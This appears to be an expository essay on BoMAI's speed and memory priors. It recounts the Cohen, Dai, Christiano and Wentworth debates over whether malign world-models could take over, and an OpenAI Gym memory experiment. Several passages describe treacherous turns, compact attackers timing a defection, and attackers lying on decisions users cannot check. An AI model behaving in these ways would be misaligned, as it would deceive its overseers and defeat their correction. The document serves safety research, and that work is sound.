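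BoMAI combines a steep time penalty with a proof that the agent learns. Its original prior multiplies a world-model's weight by β for each step the model may take in an episode.

In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen explained why BoMAI needed a new speed prior. Existing speed priors give zero probability to any infinite sequence, because printing it would take forever. An inductor that averages over all hypotheses can still predict well, but BoMAI acts on the single world-model with the most weight. Cohen found that the usual proofs fail for such an agent if the true world has zero weight. The new prior bases the penalty on a limit on computation steps per episode, so a world that runs forever has a finite penalty as long as no episode needs more than some fixed number of steps.

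*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes. BoMAI is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from doing so, and this probability falls to zero. The proof holds for any positive weight on the true world, however small, so a very small β can't prevent learning forever.

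Wei Dai noticed that this also limits what the penalty can achieve. The penalty for a world-model doesn't grow with the number of episodes, but any advantage in accuracy accumulates. Suppose one world-model uses 1,000 steps per episode, and another uses a million and predicts 10 bits better in each episode. With β = 1/2, each step adds one bit to the penalty, so the slower model takes the lead after about 100,000 episodes. A smaller β delays this but doesn't prevent it. With β = 1/1,024, the slower model takes the lead after about a million episodes.

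Dai concluded that BoMAI would go through the same stages for any β, using more and more accurate approximations of quantum physics until it reached an exact simulation. If a malign world-model could take over along the way at a high β, Dai saw no reason why the same couldn't happen at a low β, given enough time.

Cohen replied that the penalty only has to outweigh simplicity when a harmless and a malign world-model are equally accurate; it doesn't have to outweigh accuracy. Suppose the malign model is 1,000 bits shorter but takes 10,000 more steps per episode. A penalty of more than 0.1 bits per step (β below about 0.93) then keeps the harmless model ahead however long the agent runs. If the malign model takes only ten more steps, the penalty has to exceed 100 bits per step, so β has to be below 2^(−100).

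Dai asked why a malign model couldn't be so much shorter than a very complex harmless one that no reasonable β would be enough, and pointed out that a longer run gives more malign models a chance to win. Cohen answered that his proof gives one value of β that works for all world-models at once. He read the theorem correctly, but it assumes that malign models waste computation, which Dai doubted. Dai thought informal reasoning couldn't settle the matter and somebody needed to work out the mathematics.

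### Looking for a safe value of β

Dai thought there might be a range of β in which BoMAI was both safe and useful enough, for instance, to explain how to build a safe AI without BoMAI's restrictions. But Dai knew of no argument that such a range exists, and looking for it by trial and error could be dangerous. Cohen advised users to "approach from below", starting with a tiny β, which gives harmless random predictions, and increasing it gradually.

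Dai objected that the user would still need to know how wide the safe range is, because one increase too many could overshoot it. The user would also need to know how capable BoMAI becomes before it stops being safe. If it becomes dangerous before it becomes useful, approaching from below produces only useless agents.

In response, Cohen proposed keeping β at a safe value and excluding every world-model that takes fewer than s steps per episode. The user would start doing this after collecting enough data for human-level performance to be possible. The threshold s would start at 1 and rise by a constant factor each episode until BoMAI performed as well as a human. With a low β, the leading model should be one of the fastest that the threshold allows.

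Suppose an adequate harmless model takes 10^15 steps per episode, and its malign counterpart takes twice as many. If the step limit s rises by 10% each time, it reaches 10^15 after about 360 increases, and the user stops well before 2 × 10^15. But if the malign model is only 1% slower, a single 10% increase can raise s past both models' step counts.

Cohen's proposal assumes that malign models are slower by at least some constant factor. That is plausible for a model that has to simulate the outside world throughout each episode, but much less so for a compact attacker, which might need only a few thousand extra steps out of 10^15 to check whether it is time to defect. Cohen said he needed to think the proposal through more carefully.

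Christiano thought the only good arguments that a time penalty excludes agents apply when the penalty is so steep that program length hardly matters. His question about minimal circuits was about such a penalty. He added that the required steepness depends on physics, since a world that takes more computation to predict needs a larger penalty. A user would therefore have to know a good deal about the world before choosing a prior for learning about it.

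### A penalty on memory instead of time

In the version of the paper published in 2020, β penalizes memory. Each world-model is a Turing machine. During an episode it prints observations and rewards, and it can use only a work tape with ℓ cells. Between episodes it can't print, but it can also use a second tape of unlimited length. The prior multiplies a machine's weight by β^ℓ, so it penalizes only the memory available during an episode.

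This design relies on BoMAI's sealed room. Nothing that happens outside can affect the room before the episode ends, so an accurate world-model can leave the outside world frozen and update it afterwards, when memory use isn't penalized. A dangerous model can't postpone this computation. Suppose a model predicts that the reward is whatever number the computer's memory contains a year later. BoMAI might then try to trick the operator into tampering with the computer after leaving the room. To predict that reward during the episode, the model has to compute what the operator will do outside, which Cohen and colleagues expect to take extra memory.

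They call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the same episode. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the true world. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

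The proof works as follows:

1. Combine all the world-models that use more memory than the true one into a single rival.
2. If the true model starts with more than c times the rival's weight, the chance that the rival keeps returning to the lead forever is less than 1/c.
3. A smaller β makes c larger, so BoMAI very probably ends up with models that use no more memory than the true one.
4. BoMAI's leading model also becomes accurate in the long run. By the assumption, an accurate model with so little memory must be benign.

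The second step shows how large the penalty must be. The true model and its closest rivals may differ by only one cell of memory, so the penalty for one cell must outweigh any advantage a rival has in simplicity. If the machine that computes the true world has a weight of 2^(−2000) before the memory penalty, reducing the chance of failure to one in a billion requires a penalty of about 2,030 bits per cell.

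Such a penalty would make learning very slow. Suppose the true model needs a million cells, and a cruder one needs half as many but predicts 0.01 bits worse per observation. The true model starts about a billion bits behind and needs roughly 100 billion observations to catch up, which would take more than 3,000 years at one per second. A milder penalty might work in practice, but nothing in the proof supports this.

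*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) includes a Turing machine's internal state in the measure of memory, because the state can also store information. Doubling the number of possible states is equivalent to adding a cell, so the paper defines a machine's space as ℓ + log S, where S is its number of states. A machine with 1,024 states counts as having ten extra cells.

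The new prior doesn't penalize running time between episodes, so a program could simulate a universe for 2^399 steps there without losing any weight. The Space Requirements Assumption doesn't exclude a model that will later take a treacherous turn either, because it covers only models that stay accurate about everything that actually happens from a given point on. Only the fourth step of the proof removes treacherous models, and it does so eventually, perhaps after they have defected.

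### The experiment on memory use

Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified form of the assumption, namely that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used user-submitted results from the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of control tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. They measured an environment's size by the number of variables that describe its state, and an agent's memory by the number of units in the widest hidden layer of its neural network.

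For each task, they considered only neural-network agents that scored above the median, and picked the one that used the least memory. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels, because the number of pixels says little about the size of the environment. Ten tasks remained:

| Task | State variables | Units in widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
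| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Memory generally increased with the size of the environment. But size was not the only influence, because the two walking tasks with 24 variables differed in memory by a factor of four. The agents' designers also chose the network widths themselves and did not have to find the smallest network that would work.

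The authors presented the results as preliminary evidence, mainly to show that experiments can bear on the assumption. They suggested that a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they hadn't found suitable data. Even that test would provide little evidence about compact attackers, because it would measure how much memory it takes to model the extra surroundings, whereas an attacker may need only enough memory to recognize a good moment to defect.

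### One error at the wrong moment

BoMAI's safety theorem covers only the agent's eventual behavior. Christiano pointed out that it allows aliens to cause trouble any finite number of times. Their world-model loses weight each time they make the agent do something strange, so they must eventually stop. This is reassuring only if nothing irreversible happens first. Dai asked for a limit on how long the dangerous period could last, but Cohen did not have one.

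Cohen and colleagues make only informal claims about this period. They expect BoMAI to learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems reasonable for an agent that starts out ignorant, but it doesn't answer Dai's concern about a world-model that already contains an intelligent alien.

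An inductor that only makes predictions has a similar problem, because the bound on its total loss doesn't limit when the losses occur. If the honest hypothesis has a penalty of 10,060 bits, the bound allows about 500 forecasts that give the truth a probability of one in a million, since each adds about 20 bits to the loss.

An attacker that predicts more accurately than the honest hypothesis could mislead the user repeatedly without falling behind. If it gives the truth a probability of 1% when it lies, instead of ruling it out, it loses fewer than seven bits. With an advantage of 0.01 bits per observation, it regains them within 700 observations. The bound still holds because the attacker's better predictions between lies offset these losses.

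In a review of Xu's post, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that loss bounds nevertheless leave attackers very little influence. In any computable world, the universal prior predicts as well as the best program once it has enough data, so attackers can't keep any long-term influence. If the user trains the inductor on enough data before asking it for anything, the problem should disappear, although nobody can compute how much data is enough.

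Wentworth noted that the guarantee doesn't cover worlds that depend on the inductor's own output, because the universal prior is uncomputable, which makes those worlds uncomputable too. For example, a forecast can influence a government's decision and so make the predicted outcome more likely. Wentworth concluded that attackers are a danger only in certain environments, and expected the problem to go away once researchers understood how a predictor should reason about a world that contains it.

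If the inductor uses a speed prior, a world that contains it is computable, but simulating that world exactly can take so long that the prior gives the hypothesis almost no weight. Filan and colleagues' guarantee for polynomial-time data may not cover such a world, so a time penalty doesn't remove Wentworth's exception.

Christiano replied that attackers could wait for important decisions on which the user gets no feedback. He agreed that a malign prior wouldn't matter if the user got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from mistakes. But he didn't see how a better theory of predictors inside their own worlds would help with the remaining decisions.

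Wentworth thought the real difficulty was knowing which answer is correct. If people can recognize correct answers to every kind of question, they can put examples of each kind in the training data, and an attacker that lies about them will lose its weight before anyone relies on it. Christiano answered that people also have to find the inputs on which the attacker would lie. They can look for these in advance or correct the system after it fails, but correcting it afterward doesn't work if the first failure is a catastrophe. He thought many systems might meet such inputs and fail at about the same time.

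More data doesn't help when the user can't check an answer. An attacker that agrees with the honest hypothesis on everything the user can observe has exactly the same loss, so the ratio between their weights never changes. If the attacker starts 30 bits behind, it has about a billionth of the honest hypothesis's weight, however much data arrives. If the two start with equal weight, the attacker has as much influence as the honest hypothesis on every decision that nobody can check.
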